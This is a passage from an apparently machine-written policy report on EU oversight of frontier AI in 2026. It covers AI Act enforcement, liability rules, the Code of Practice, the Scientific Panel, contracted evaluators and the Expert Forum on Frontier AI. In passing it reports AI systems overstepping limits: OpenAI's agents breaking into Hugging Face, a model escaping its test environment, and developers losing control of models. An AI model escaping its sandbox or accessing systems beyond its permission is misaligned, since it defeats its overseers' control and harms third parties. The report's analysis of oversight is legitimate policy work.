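Recent enforcement fits this approach. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Scientific Panel contributed some of the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after a special meeting on 9 October. The AI Office's questions also covered what the companies had changed in their risk assessment and security after the incidents. Those changes matter for models already on sale even if an escape itself fell outside the Act.

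But asking for information doesn't prove that the Commission could fine a company for an escape. The break-in at Hugging Face also took place before 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers began. The companies could argue that the Commission cannot punish a breach that was over by then. The Commission could reply that inadequate security or a missing report remained a breach after that date.

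### What the withdrawn liability rules would have changed

The AI Act lets the Commission fine companies, but the fines do not compensate victims. In September 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier for victims to sue for damages. In February 2025, it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Benifei and other lawmakers now want new liability rules.

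The proposal's two main parts would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems suspected of causing damage and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had led to what its AI did. The company could then have tried to disprove the link.

If the Belgian firm sued Velda over R1 under ordinary negligence rules, it would usually have to prove that Velda was careless, that the firm suffered damage and that the carelessness caused the damage. Causation would be difficult to prove because Velda has the logs that could explain why R1 left its test environment. Under the proposal, the firm would still have had to show that Velda had breached a duty of care meant to prevent such damage. The court could then have presumed the causal link if the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced R1's behaviour.

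The directive would have helped less with disclosure, because a model in a hacking test is not normally a high-risk system. That category depends on uses such as recruitment or credit scoring. For systems that are not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court considered causation excessively difficult to prove. The directive would also have left the dispute about testing unresolved, because the firm could have relied on the AI Act as the source of Velda's duty of care only if the Act applied to R1. Otherwise, the firm would have needed another law, for example on cybersecurity.

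The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Victims do not have to prove fault, but only individuals can claim, so the Belgian firm could not. According to Gori, a manufacturer can also argue that a product left its control against its will. He asks whether an AI company need only say that it did not want an escape to happen, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent one. Examining the precautions would be better, because an escape can surprise a careless developer as much as a careful one.

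Businesses therefore still depend largely on national negligence law or on an agreement with the developer. Huxiu notes that Hugging Face did not publicly seek to hold OpenAI responsible and instead worked with it to repair the damage. A small firm with less to offer OpenAI might have to go to court, where it would need evidence that only the developer has.

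## How outside experts influence the rules

The AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people, so the Commission gets much of the technical knowledge behind its rules from outsiders. They contribute through five main channels:

| Channel | Who takes part | What they deliver | What the Commission must do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting of the Code of Practice | 13 independent experts, with comments from about 1,000 participants | The text of the Code | Assess whether the Code is adequate and publish the result |
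| Scientific Panel | 60 independent experts | Advice and qualified alerts | Decide within two weeks whether to act on an alert |
| Advisory Forum | 174 members from companies, universities and civil society | Opinions on the whole AI Act | Nothing specific |
| Signatory Taskforce | Companies that signed the Code | Views on how to apply it | Nothing specific |
| Contracted evaluators | METR, EquiStamp and Epoch AI | Tools for judging the risk from models | Nothing beyond the contract |

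The Advisory Forum is the broadest of the standing bodies. The Commission chose its members from more than 700 applicants, according to the Italian news site CorCom, and the EU agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent seats. The Commission also gets ethics advice from an independent group that can act on request or on its own initiative. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, published in November 2026, comes from this group.

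### From six mandatory risks to four

The AI Act gave the AI Office until 2 May 2025 to prepare a code of practice. If there was no adequate code by 2 August, the Commission could write common rules itself. The Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three dealt with systemic risk. Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher in Vienna, chaired the group on risk assessment. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on company governance.

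The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. Participants had two to four weeks to comment on each draft. They did not vote on the text, and the chairs decided what to change. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late.

The first draft listed six types of systemic risk:

- cyber offence;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks;
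- loss of control;
- the use of models to automate AI research;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- large-scale discrimination.

By the third draft, providers had to examine only four risks. These still covered automated AI research, which had become part of the loss of control risk. Discrimination had moved to a second list of risks that providers only had to consider.

Several politicians who had negotiated the AI Act protested to the Commission in March 2025. They argued that a voluntary code was narrowing a law that Parliament and the Council had already agreed, because it made the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy optional. Civil society groups made the same complaint. The experts who led the drafting preferred to limit the code to risks specific to the most advanced models.

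In February 2025, Google's head of global affairs, Kent Walker, called the Code a step in the wrong direction and criticised its demand for outside testing of models. Meta called the Code's requirements unworkable.

Politicians did not get discrimination restored to the mandatory list, but the final Code does require every provider to follow a set process for finding further systemic risks, which is a firmer requirement than the one in the third draft. The rule on outside testing, which companies disliked, survived but was weakened by two exceptions. Many of the comments on the drafts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell which changes the chairs made under pressure and which they would have made anyway.

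Companies had better access to the chairs than most other participants. The AI Office held separate workshops for model providers, and in April 2025 two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, criticised this as privileged access. The Office had a practical reason, since providers know best whether a test is feasible. Providers also had influence outside the workshops, because the Code is voluntary and would have achieved little if the main companies had refused to sign it.

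### What a survey of experts would have put in the Code

The survey of 76 experts in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* offers a partial check on the result. The researchers asked how effective 27 measures would be against four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, CBRN risks, and bias and discrimination. Three measures did best overall, though support for each varied with the kind of risk:

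| Measure | Experts who thought it effective | The final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 70–91% | Requires reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |
| Third-party audits before release | 62–87% | Requires outside evaluators, with two exceptions |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% | Requires an assessment by the provider |

All three are in the Code, but the survey described stronger versions of the first two. Its incident reports included near misses, in which something goes wrong but nobody is harmed. The Code's deadlines apply to actual or suspected harm and to serious security breaches, so many near misses would not trigger them. The survey also described auditors who judge, or help judge, whether a model is safe. Under the Code, outside evaluators test the model, but the provider decides whether it is safe.

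The Code differs most from the experts' views on a measure outside the top three. Between 51% and 78% of the experts thought it would be effective for a third party, such as a regulator, to set limits that a company must not exceed, but the Code lets each company define its own risk tiers. Several experts had also warned that a company's internal assessments could be biased in favour of release, a concern that applies equally to limits the company sets for itself.

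The overlap between the survey and the Code does not show that one influenced the other. The paper is dated 14 November 2024, the day the first draft of the Code came out. Its list of measures came from existing proposals, including documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government, which the Code's drafters also knew. Rishi Bommasani, a co-author, became a vice-chair of the drafting process, though according to the paper the two roles are unrelated.

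The survey is also a poor guide to what companies would find feasible. The researchers invited 303 people, and only a quarter replied. People from industry made up 17% of those invited but 8% of those who replied (six people). The lead author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules on advanced AI. Participants had to assume that each measure would be legally required, well executed and overseen by a competent regulator. An expert who thought audits were excellent in principle but doubted that enough good auditors exist would still have rated audits highly.

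### The Scientific Panel

The European Commission appointed the Scientific Panel on 1 June 2026. According to the Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the panel's members have experience in frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and the effects of AI on society. They serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and the vice-chair is Nicolas Moës, who has led the think tank The Future Society.

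The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires that, if suitable candidates apply, the panel include at least one and at most three nationals of each EU member state and of the European Economic Area countries Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. At least four-fifths of the members, or 48 on a panel of 60, must be nationals of these 30 countries.

The members listed by the European Commission include 47 EU nationals from all 27 member states, one Icelander and one Norwegian. Another 11, including two each from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, come from elsewhere and fill all but one of the 12 places open to outsiders.

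Kai Zenner's *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025) criticised these quotas before the Commission had made its choice. Zenner works for the German MEP Axel Voss but wrote in a personal capacity. He explained that the member states had to approve the regulation and used this power to insist on national places. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have someone ready to advise on the most advanced models. He thought earlier European expert groups had too many generalists, and that the panel needed specialists who had themselves discovered what these models can do, including people in their 20s and 30s. He credited much of the Code's adoption to vice-chairs with such hands-on experience.

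The quotas have some justification. The panel also advises national authorities, and governments may trust its warnings more if its experts come from more than three or four countries. The Commission could leave a national place empty if it found no suitable candidate or needed the place to cover a field of expertise.

The quotas probably exclude less expertise than Zenner feared, because they depend on citizenship, not place of work. The University of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity counts five current or former members of one Cambridge research centre among the panel's experts. They are Irish, Italian, Spanish, Austrian and Finnish, so all five count towards the European share. The quotas also do little to ensure a variety of views, since they allow five experts to come from the same centre.

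### How independent the members must be

During the two years, a panel member may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Members must also declare any interest that could reasonably appear to compromise them, including relevant circumstances of close relatives, and the European Commission must publish these declarations. The Commission can dismiss a member who breaks the rules.

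The rules do not exclude former employees of a provider. Panel members Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, for example, used to work for OpenAI. Another member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested OpenAI's models before release. Zenner thinks such links are acceptable if enough members have none and the panel is impartial as a group. His view is realistic, since many people who understand how these companies test their models learned it by working for or with them. But it makes the choice of members for each task more important than the composition of the whole panel. The Commission chooses these members in consultation with the panel's chair and must consider possible conflicts of interest.

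The panel may not be fully independent of the AI Office. The Office's lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, was still on the European Commission's list of panel members in November. If the list is correct, he works for the Office and also belongs to the panel meant to advise it from outside. That would be awkward if the panel wanted to warn about something the Office had overlooked.

### How a qualified alert works

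The panel can issue a qualified alert about a GPAI model for two reasons: the model may create a specific danger for the Union as a whole, or it may meet the conditions for classification. The panel needs grounds for suspicion but not proof. The procedure has four steps:

1. Members prepare the alert, on their own initiative if they wish. It must name a contact point at the provider, describe the facts and give reasons.
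2. A simple majority of the panel approves it. With 60 members, that means 31 votes.
3. The AI Office receives the alert through a secure interface and has two weeks to process it. It can ask for more information, and the two weeks only start once the alert is complete.
4. The Office either closes the alert or, after informing the AI Board, takes measures such as demanding documents or testing the model. If it acts, a rapporteur and two other panel members advise the Commission on the measures.

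Suppose three members suspect that V3, a model from the invented company Velda, helps attackers far more than Velda has admitted. They win the vote, and the alert reaches the Office on 1 March. The Office would normally have to decide by 15 March. If it asks for further evidence on 10 March and gets it on 20 March, the deadline moves to 3 April. An attacker could do a lot of damage before then, although the Office can use its powers at any time without waiting for an alert.

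Some of the rules make it harder for the panel to issue alerts. The panel can ask the European Commission to obtain confidential documents from a provider, but only the rapporteur and the two contributors may see them, so the other members would have to vote on an alert without having read some of the evidence. The Commission also pays members only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so those who prepare an alert on their own initiative do so unpaid.

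The Office's duty to respond is weak as well. Under Article 90, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert but does not have to. The Office must explain why if it refuses to request documents on the panel's behalf, but the regulation does not require it to explain why it closes an alert, which is the more serious decision. It should give the panel those reasons too, because otherwise the experts cannot tell whether their evidence was too weak or the Office was reluctant to act.

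By early December 2026, neither the Commission nor the press had reported a qualified alert. There may have been a confidential one, since the regulation does not list alerts among the documents the panel must publish. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that the Commission planned to rely on alerts during the year before its full powers began. Alerts did not play that part, because the panel had no members for the first ten of those twelve months. Applications were open until September 2025, and the members took office in June 2026.

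So far, the panel has had more effect through ordinary advice. In October 2026, it held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of models, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and models that improve themselves. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission, the panel began planning its longer-term work on 23 November, when it first met in person. The topics included the Code's four named risks, evaluation methods and "socio-technical risks", which arise from how people and institutions use a technology. The last topic could bring discrimination back into the discussion, since the effects of discrimination depend heavily on how employers and lenders use a model.

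### The Signatory Taskforce

The companies that signed the Code discuss its application with the Commission in the Signatory Taskforce. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* describes the third meeting, which covered forecasting and harmful manipulation.

The Code requires providers to forecast when they will reach a higher risk tier, and the taskforce discussed structured forecasting methods. The Commission is also considering combined forecasts for the whole industry, which would account for computing capacity, algorithmic efficiency and data availability.

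A combined forecast could help officials plan. If most companies expected a much more dangerous class of hacking models within eight months, the AI Office would know to have its tests ready by then. However, each company defines its own tiers. Velda's highest tier for cyber offence starts at attacks that would take an expert 40 hours, while a competitor's might start at 80, so an average of their forecast dates would mix two levels of danger. The companies would first have to forecast something they all measure the same way, such as the length of attack a model can complete.

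The discussion of manipulation was about realistic scenarios for testing. The same model may behave differently in a chatbot, in another company's application and as an agent that acts for its user. A test in which volunteers chat with a model for 15 minutes is weak evidence about an agent that can write to thousands of people on its own.

The taskforce can make the Code more workable because its members run the tests. They also share an interest in tests that are cheap and easy to pass. The panel's experts could correct for this if the AI Office asked them to review what the companies propose.

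### Evaluators who work for the Commission

The Commission also pays for outside expertise. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* reports that the Commission awarded contracts in late 2025 to the non-profits METR and Epoch AI, and to EquiStamp, an American company that looks for weaknesses in AI systems. METR and EquiStamp are to build tools that officials can use to judge how the risk from powerful models changes. The procurement records describe the subject as loss of control.

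These contractors help officials form their own view, while the outside evaluators that the Code requires companies to use provide evidence for the companies' risk assessments. The same organisation can do both. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, according to The Irish Times. Its stated policy is to take no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it needs their cooperation to test unreleased models. Companies might not invite back an evaluator that published harsh findings.

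The AI Office is trying to define how independent an evaluator should be. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a July 2026 workshop where the Office proposed scoring evaluators on their knowledge and skills, and on their freedom from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Experts from 19 organisations commented on the criteria.

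A score could be more useful than a pass or fail. An evaluator that earns 5% of its income from one provider is less dependent than one that earns 60%, though neither is completely independent. But the Office selected the participants partly for their experience evaluating GPAI models, so some of them will probably be scored under the system they helped design. This gives them a reason to favour criteria that they meet and new competitors do not. The Office has published its response to their comments and describes its views as provisional, which gives others a chance to object.

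### Do companies and a small circle have too much influence?

Critics have two worries, and the evidence for them differs. One is that companies shape the rules that apply to them. Companies had their own workshops during the drafting, have their own taskforce now, and could threaten not to sign. But they would clearly have written a different Code. It requires outside testing, which Google had opposed, and Meta refused to sign it. Companies seem to have had enough influence to soften particular duties but not to remove them.

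The other worry is that the same experts hold several roles. Four of the 13 people who led the drafting of the Code now sit on the Scientific Panel: Bengio, Samwald, Céline Castets-Renard and Markus Anderljung. Bengio also led the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. Another member of the Scientific Panel, Hjalmar Wijk, has been a researcher at METR, which works for the Commission and investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

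Nothing about this is improper, and these experts often want stricter rules than the companies do. Beth Barnes, the head of METR, said on a podcast that people "should freak out" about the risk from AI. But people who read the same papers and attend the same conferences may overlook the same things. If the experts who helped write the Code also advise on whether it works, they may be slow to notice its flaws.

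The usual reply is that few others have the necessary knowledge. Testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities takes skills that hardly anyone had five years ago, and most people who have them now have worked with the companies or with one another. A panel that excluded all of them would depend more on what the companies chose to tell it. Zenner makes much the same argument when he asks for specialists instead of generalists.

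This reply is convincing for technical questions, such as whether a low test score means that a model is harmless. It is much weaker for deciding which harms should require assessment. Knowing how to test a model for hacking ability does not qualify someone to decide that hacking matters more than discrimination. The drafters had good legal arguments for a narrow list, but the choice also had political consequences, which is why the politicians who had negotiated the Act objected to it.

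The Scientific Panel is somewhat broader than the critics suggest. It includes the philosopher Judith Simon and the legal scholars Michèle Finck and Castets-Renard, as well as many academics with no obvious link to the largest AI companies. If at least three members request it, the chair may also ask for a public-interest hearing with outside stakeholders, and the European Commission must publish who took part and what they concluded. A hearing on discrimination by widely used models would be a good first use of this power, because employers, job applicants and equality bodies know things about that harm that specialists in testing models do not.

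## What the Expert Forum on Frontier AI concluded

The Expert Forum on Frontier AI's task is to advise on how Europe can build the most advanced models or secure access to other countries' models, whereas the Scientific Panel and the Signatory Taskforce help the AI Office apply the AI Act. The Forum is part of the European Frontier AI Initiative, which the Commission announced in October 2025 and launched a month later at a summit in Berlin. The call for applications, the European Commission's *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI* (2026), lists the Initiative's aims as competitiveness, sovereignty and security.

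The AI Office published a report on the Forum's first meeting on 15 July 2026. According to the European Commission's summary, *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026), the report is not exhaustive and "does not reflect the official position of the Commission".

### Who took part, and on what terms

More than 100 experts took part. Agenda Digitale (2026), an Italian publication on digital policy, breaks them down as follows:

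- nine European AI developers, including Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs;
- about 50 technical researchers;
- about 40 experts from companies and investors;
- about 20 experts from think tanks and academia.

Representatives of member states and Commission departments also took part. According to Agenda Digitale's *Intelligenza artificiale, la via per la sovranità secondo l'AI Office* (2026), the companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon. Europe depends on some of these companies, and they joined the discussion of how to reduce that dependence.

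The AI Office scheduled the meeting for 23 April from 13:30 to 18:00, online. That left less than three minutes per expert, so the written statements of up to five pages each may have mattered as much as the discussion.

People who applied as individual experts had to act in a personal capacity and in the public interest, but that role is hard to separate from their jobs. In *Expression of interest to participate in a European expert forum*, Sax (2026) applied as an individual, but the evidence he attached was two policy submissions by The App Association, the trade body he chairs. It is unclear whether the AI Office admitted him.

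The Forum met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The rule helps senior people speak frankly, but it also means outsiders can't tell whether a call for faster data-centre permits came from an independent researcher or from a company that wants to build a data centre. The list of experts is public, but it doesn't link anyone to a recommendation.

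### From better models to weaker oversight

The experts begin their argument about risk with capabilities. In about three years, frontier models went from performing poorly at basic mathematics and programming to approaching the limits of what current tests can measure. The experts think AI could match or surpass people at all cognitive tasks within a decade or sooner, though they acknowledge that any such extrapolation is uncertain.

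Leading developers also increasingly use their best models to automate research on the next ones. Several experts see this as a move towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor without people.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters for policy. Suppose two developers each need 12 months to produce a new generation of models, and one of them uses each generation to work 1.5 times as fast on the next. Its later generations take 8, 5.3 and 3.6 months, so it completes four in about 29 months, while its competitor completes two. But if half of the original 12 months consists of training runs that AI can't shorten, the four generations take about 38 months, and the competitor completes three. How fast the leader pulls away therefore depends on how much of the work AI can speed up, which nobody knows yet.

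The experts also point out that developers use their most capable models internally before any release. The gains then go to a few companies, and public authorities have an incomplete picture of the models' abilities and dangers. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) similarly warns that governments may recognise new threats from weapons or cyberattacks too late if automated research makes models improve faster. It is disputed whether the AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally.

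The experts say that cyber capabilities are improving particularly quickly. They cite a model that found a 27-year-old vulnerability in a security-focused operating system used in critical infrastructure. They conclude that the abilities behind economic and scientific progress also increase security risks to the Union and its member states.

AISI's later tests support the argument's claim about cyber capabilities. A day after the report came out, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents, which involved at least one unreleased model. The claim about recursive self-improvement is weaker, because it is some experts' interpretation of where current practice leads. Developers can automate much of their programming and still need people to choose which experiments to run.

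### The figures behind the strategy

The experts draw a second conclusion from the same trends, that Europe is running out of time to catch up. They think the next one to two years could be decisive. Agenda Digitale reports these figures:

| Measure | Europe's position |
|---|---|
| Share of the world economy | About 15% |
| Share of the world's AI computing capacity | About 5% |
| Share of the world's venture funding for AI | About 6% |
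| Revenue of European frontier developers | About 1% of their non-European competitors' revenue |
| Industrial electricity prices in 2025 | More than twice the American level and about 50% above the Chinese level |

The United States has nearly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI figures cited in the Centre for Future Generations' *Special Compute Zones*. The two leading developers, neither of them European, reached a combined annualised revenue of about $60 billion in spring 2026. The experts add that such companies still make operating losses and raise huge amounts of capital, and that nobody has yet demonstrated a lasting business model at the frontier.

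The experts suggest raising Europe's share of computing capacity to 15% by 2030, in line with its share of the world economy. This would take far more than tripling Europe's present capacity, because they also estimate that world capacity doubles about every seven months. At that rate, world capacity would grow about 116-fold in four years, and Europe would need roughly 350 times its present capacity. Even if world capacity doubled only once a year, Europe would need 48 times its present capacity.

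The EU's main project so far is the AI Gigafactories, very large computing centres for AI. Sixteen member states submitted non-binding expressions of interest worth more than €230 billion. The Commission is mobilising about €30 billion for seven gigafactories, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* (2026).

Martens (2024), of the Brussels think tank Bruegel, had already judged the cost of catching up with the leading companies' computing centres too high for EU budgets. The Forum says private investors should pay for most of it once Europe has removed the barriers that put them off. An independent strategy with the same 15% target combines €100 billion from Europe with €1.5 trillion from private investors, or €15 for every €1 Europe commits, according to Tech.eu's *Europe at "acute risk of marginalisation" unless billions in AI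 funding committed* (2026). Those investors would be putting their money into a market where the Forum's own experts doubt that anyone has a lasting business model.

### What the experts recommend

The experts describe computing infrastructure, and the energy to run it, as the most urgent priorities for the next two years. Their main proposals for building European capabilities are:

- Computing and energy: "data centre acceleration zones" would have a single office for permits, clean power on site and reused grid connections, for instance at former coal plants.
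- Capital: a European AI fund modelled on national sovereign wealth funds would work alongside the EU's investment institutions. Successful companies now often lack money to grow and may end up with foreign buyers.
- Data law: legislators would exempt model training from parts of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and widen the copyright exception for text and data mining. Rights holders would receive payments based on what models produce, through collecting societies.
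- Talent: a digital technology visa would be valid across member states and available in English.

The zones might not make Europe much more independent. SOMO's *EU's data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power* points out that large American companies are also the biggest tenants of data centres owned by others. Barring them from owning sites in the zones would therefore not stop them from using much of the new capacity. The EU could reserve some of that capacity for European developers, but this might deter the investors it needs.

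The proposed data protection exemption addresses a real legal problem. If a model has memorised someone's address, a court might treat the model itself as personal data, and its developer can't easily delete one person's details from billions of parameters. But an exemption would weaken the law that Italy used against ChatGPT in 2023, so the exemption's value depends on what protection would remain for people whose data a model reveals.

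The experts understand sovereignty as the ability to access frontier models from anywhere, choose between providers, control how the models operate in Europe and benefit from their use. They do not think Europe must build everything itself, but they consider less advanced models only an imperfect substitute. They refer to a recent case in which European governments could not get timely access to a frontier system that mattered for national security. They don't name the system, but the description fits Claude Mythos.

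To improve Europe's bargaining position, the experts propose a summit with "trusted partners": the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand and India. Agenda Digitale says the United States is not included because it is the source of both frontier models and the risk that Europe loses access to them. Such a coalition cannot guarantee access to American models, but its members could negotiate together.

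The experts believe Europe has substantial leverage, mainly because American and Chinese AI infrastructure could not exist in its present form without European chip-making equipment. RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* says Europe has only limited leverage in the AI value chain. Both views can be partly right. Refusing to export the machines would be a powerful threat, but it would also hurt European manufacturers and the partners who buy from them, so Europe could hardly use it in an ordinary dispute over access to one model.

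### Where participants disagreed

Some experts want Europe to skip the current approach and pursue alternatives, such as robotics, more efficient designs or "world models", which learn to predict how an environment behaves. Others doubt that Europe could lead a new approach before it has mastered the current one. They also note that developers have used past efficiency gains to do more with the same computers, so a more efficient design might not reduce the need for data centres. The report does not resolve the dispute, but the experts broadly support a few high-risk research projects where Europe has a credible chance of leading, which could include projects from each side.

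ePotentia's *The gaps in Europe's Frontier AI Strategy* (2026), which a Belgian AI company published a week before the meeting, disputes how Europe spends its research money. ePotentia describes EU-funded projects that spend 18 months training a new model, only to find that three freely available ones already outperform it. It would rather fund the work of adapting existing open models to science and industry, which reviewers tend to dismiss as unoriginal.

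ePotentia also doubts that training computation identifies the main dangers. It expects propaganda campaigns to use huge numbers of small, cheap models that fall far below the AI Act's threshold. In chemistry, it argues, a dangerous question often looks like a doctoral student's request for help with a failed purification, so a filter that blocks one also blocks the other.

Its remedy is publicly funded protective software that any European company could place in front of any model. If someone found a new way to misuse models, experts would update the software once for everybody. This would help the many small companies that can't build good safeguards themselves, a problem the model-based rules leave open. But it would do nothing against a propagandist who runs a downloaded model on their own computers, which ePotentia considers the most serious manipulation threat.

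### Would a European frontier developer reduce the risk?

The experts' two conclusions are in tension. If frontier AI is becoming more dangerous and harder to supervise, another developer at the frontier could make matters worse. Competing states have incentives to put speed before safety, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Strengthening AI trustworthiness*. A European developer would probably also use its best models internally before releasing them. Officials might hesitate to restrict the only European model at the frontier. In 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for such models partly to protect their own developers.

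The opposing arguments concern knowledge and leverage. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* treats the ability to develop and evaluate frontier systems independently as a condition for shaping global rules. Officials could recruit people who had trained such models, and a European company could show officials its model without a foreign government's permission. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), part of a scenario project, adds that control over computing capacity increasingly determines geopolitical leverage.

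Gaining knowledge is the weaker reason for building a European model, because Europe can acquire much of that knowledge in other ways. AISI became a leading tester of frontier models without training any itself. According to the cybersecurity news site The Record, the Commission plans to support an EU capacity for evaluating models in 2027, and notes that most independent evaluators are outside the Union. Expanding that capacity would improve supervision without adding a competitor in frontier AI.

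Bargaining power is a stronger reason to support European developers, but those with 1% of their competitors' revenue are too far behind to give Europe much of it. They are also too far behind to create the danger of making the leaders hurry. Both effects would grow if the strategy worked. The Commission could reduce the danger by attaching conditions to its support, such as reserving public computing capacity for developers that let outsiders test a model before their own staff use it widely. This would make European developers easier to supervise than their competitors, though some might then prefer to rent computers elsewhere.

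### What has happened since July

The AI Office promised to group the recommendations by priority, hold further exchanges and publish updates. By early December 2026, it did not appear to have published the grouping or held a second full meeting.

The Commission's leaders have emphasized using AI more than building it. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, citing Politico, reports that Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, told the commissioners on 4 September to worry less about winning the race to develop AI. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen made a similar point in a speech that month. This emphasis fits the Forum's aim of benefiting from AI wherever it comes from, but fits less well with the urgency about computing capacity, although the Commission also estimates that technological sovereignty will require at least €500 billion.

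The concern about self-improvement has had a clearer follow-up among the bodies that advise on the AI Act. The Scientific Panel discussed it in October, and on 16 November the AI Office briefed the Advisory Forum on the automation of AI research, capabilities and incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Office has also invited experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk (European Commission, *Call for participants*). If the term means evaluators working inside a developer, these evaluations could let officials see models before release. Neither step necessarily resulted from the Expert Forum, since the July incidents had made the subject urgent anyway.

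### One office for promotion and enforcement

The EU AI Office collects recommendations for making European AI more competitive and also enforces the law on AI models. Commentators have paid little attention to this. Agenda Digitale notes the double role but doesn't allege a conflict of interest. *EU AI Office report points to governance expectations for frontier AI*, an article from the compliance news service GRIP, treats the report as a sign of what officials may expect from companies. Companies have reason to read it that way, since the same office will judge their conduct, but the report creates no duties.

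The arrangement can help officials supervise developers, because discussing chips, investment and research with them reveals things such as how much companies rely on unreleased models. But an office responsible for helping companies may become reluctant to punish them. Anthropic's experience is mildly reassuring, because the company took part in the Forum in April and still received a formal request for information in August. A European developer such as Mistral AI would be a harder test, since its success is one of the Frontier AI Initiative's aims. The Office could reduce the risk by separating the officials who investigate a company from those who promote European AI, and by disclosing the meetings it holds with developers in either role.

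## What think tanks and campaign groups ask for

Think tanks and campaign groups publish their demands under their own names, so readers can ask who funds the groups and who would benefit. The Expert Forum's rules, by contrast, kept its participants' contributions anonymous. Some groups want more supervisors or a power to approve models before release, while others want simpler rules. Several are more concerned with Europe's future access to much more capable models than with the AI Act.

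### More supervisors on better contracts

Pour Demain, a think tank working in Switzerland and Brussels, wants at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose AI models by 2030. According to Christoph, Pour Demain judged the AI Office's planned staff and budget too small for its enforcement work. He adds that the Commission's Digital Services Act team had more staff, as well as years of experience with competition cases.

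The target covers only the Office's supervisors. Even if the Commission fills the 40 or so posts it expects to add to the compliance and safety units in 2027, it will still need roughly 50 more supervisors over the following three years. Some of the Office's growth also serves other purposes. In November 2025, *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported a plan to hire 53 people to handle the enforcement tasks that the AI Omnibus would centralise and to run a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out AI systems under supervision.

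A higher target achieves little if too few suitable people apply or stay. Transformer, citing the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, reports that the UK's AISI began with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million. At least two of the Office's staff moved to AISI in a single year.

Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, attributes part of AISI's success to its hiring rules. The British government counts the pay of its technical experts as research spending, which lets it offer them twice the normal civil service salary. It also approves recruitment faster. The AI Office gives its technology specialists contracts that it renews each year, for six years at most. Farrell wants the Commission to offer permanent contracts and look for similar ways to raise pay.

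His proposal would make Pour Demain's easier to carry out. Even if all 160 supervisors had six-year contracts and nobody left early, the Office would have to replace about 27 a year. Many would leave just as they had learned how the companies work.

### Joining British testing to European powers

Farrell argues more broadly that the EU should combine its legal powers with Britain's speed and expertise. AISI published its tests of Claude Mythos Preview within six days of Anthropic's announcement, and two days later the British government warned business leaders about the risk. In the EU, the experts are several levels below the politicians who would have to act.

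He therefore wants the EU to build testing capacity like AISI's and to connect its experts directly with the Commission's leaders when a model's abilities jump. He also suggests rapid-response groups like those under the Digital Services Act, and AI advisers for national leaders.

Cooperation with AISI could help before the EU has built that capacity. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) notes that the two bodies have overlapping mandates and sorts their possible relations into four levels, from close collaboration to complete separation. In September 2026, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen committed the EU to joint work with Britain, Canada and others on model evaluation and early warning, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026).

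If AISI passed its findings to the AI Office, which can fine companies, some companies might stop showing AISI their unreleased models, and both governments would then know less. AISI and the Office could avoid much of this problem by sharing test methods and simulated networks instead, and leaving the Office to test each model under its own powers.

### Approval before release

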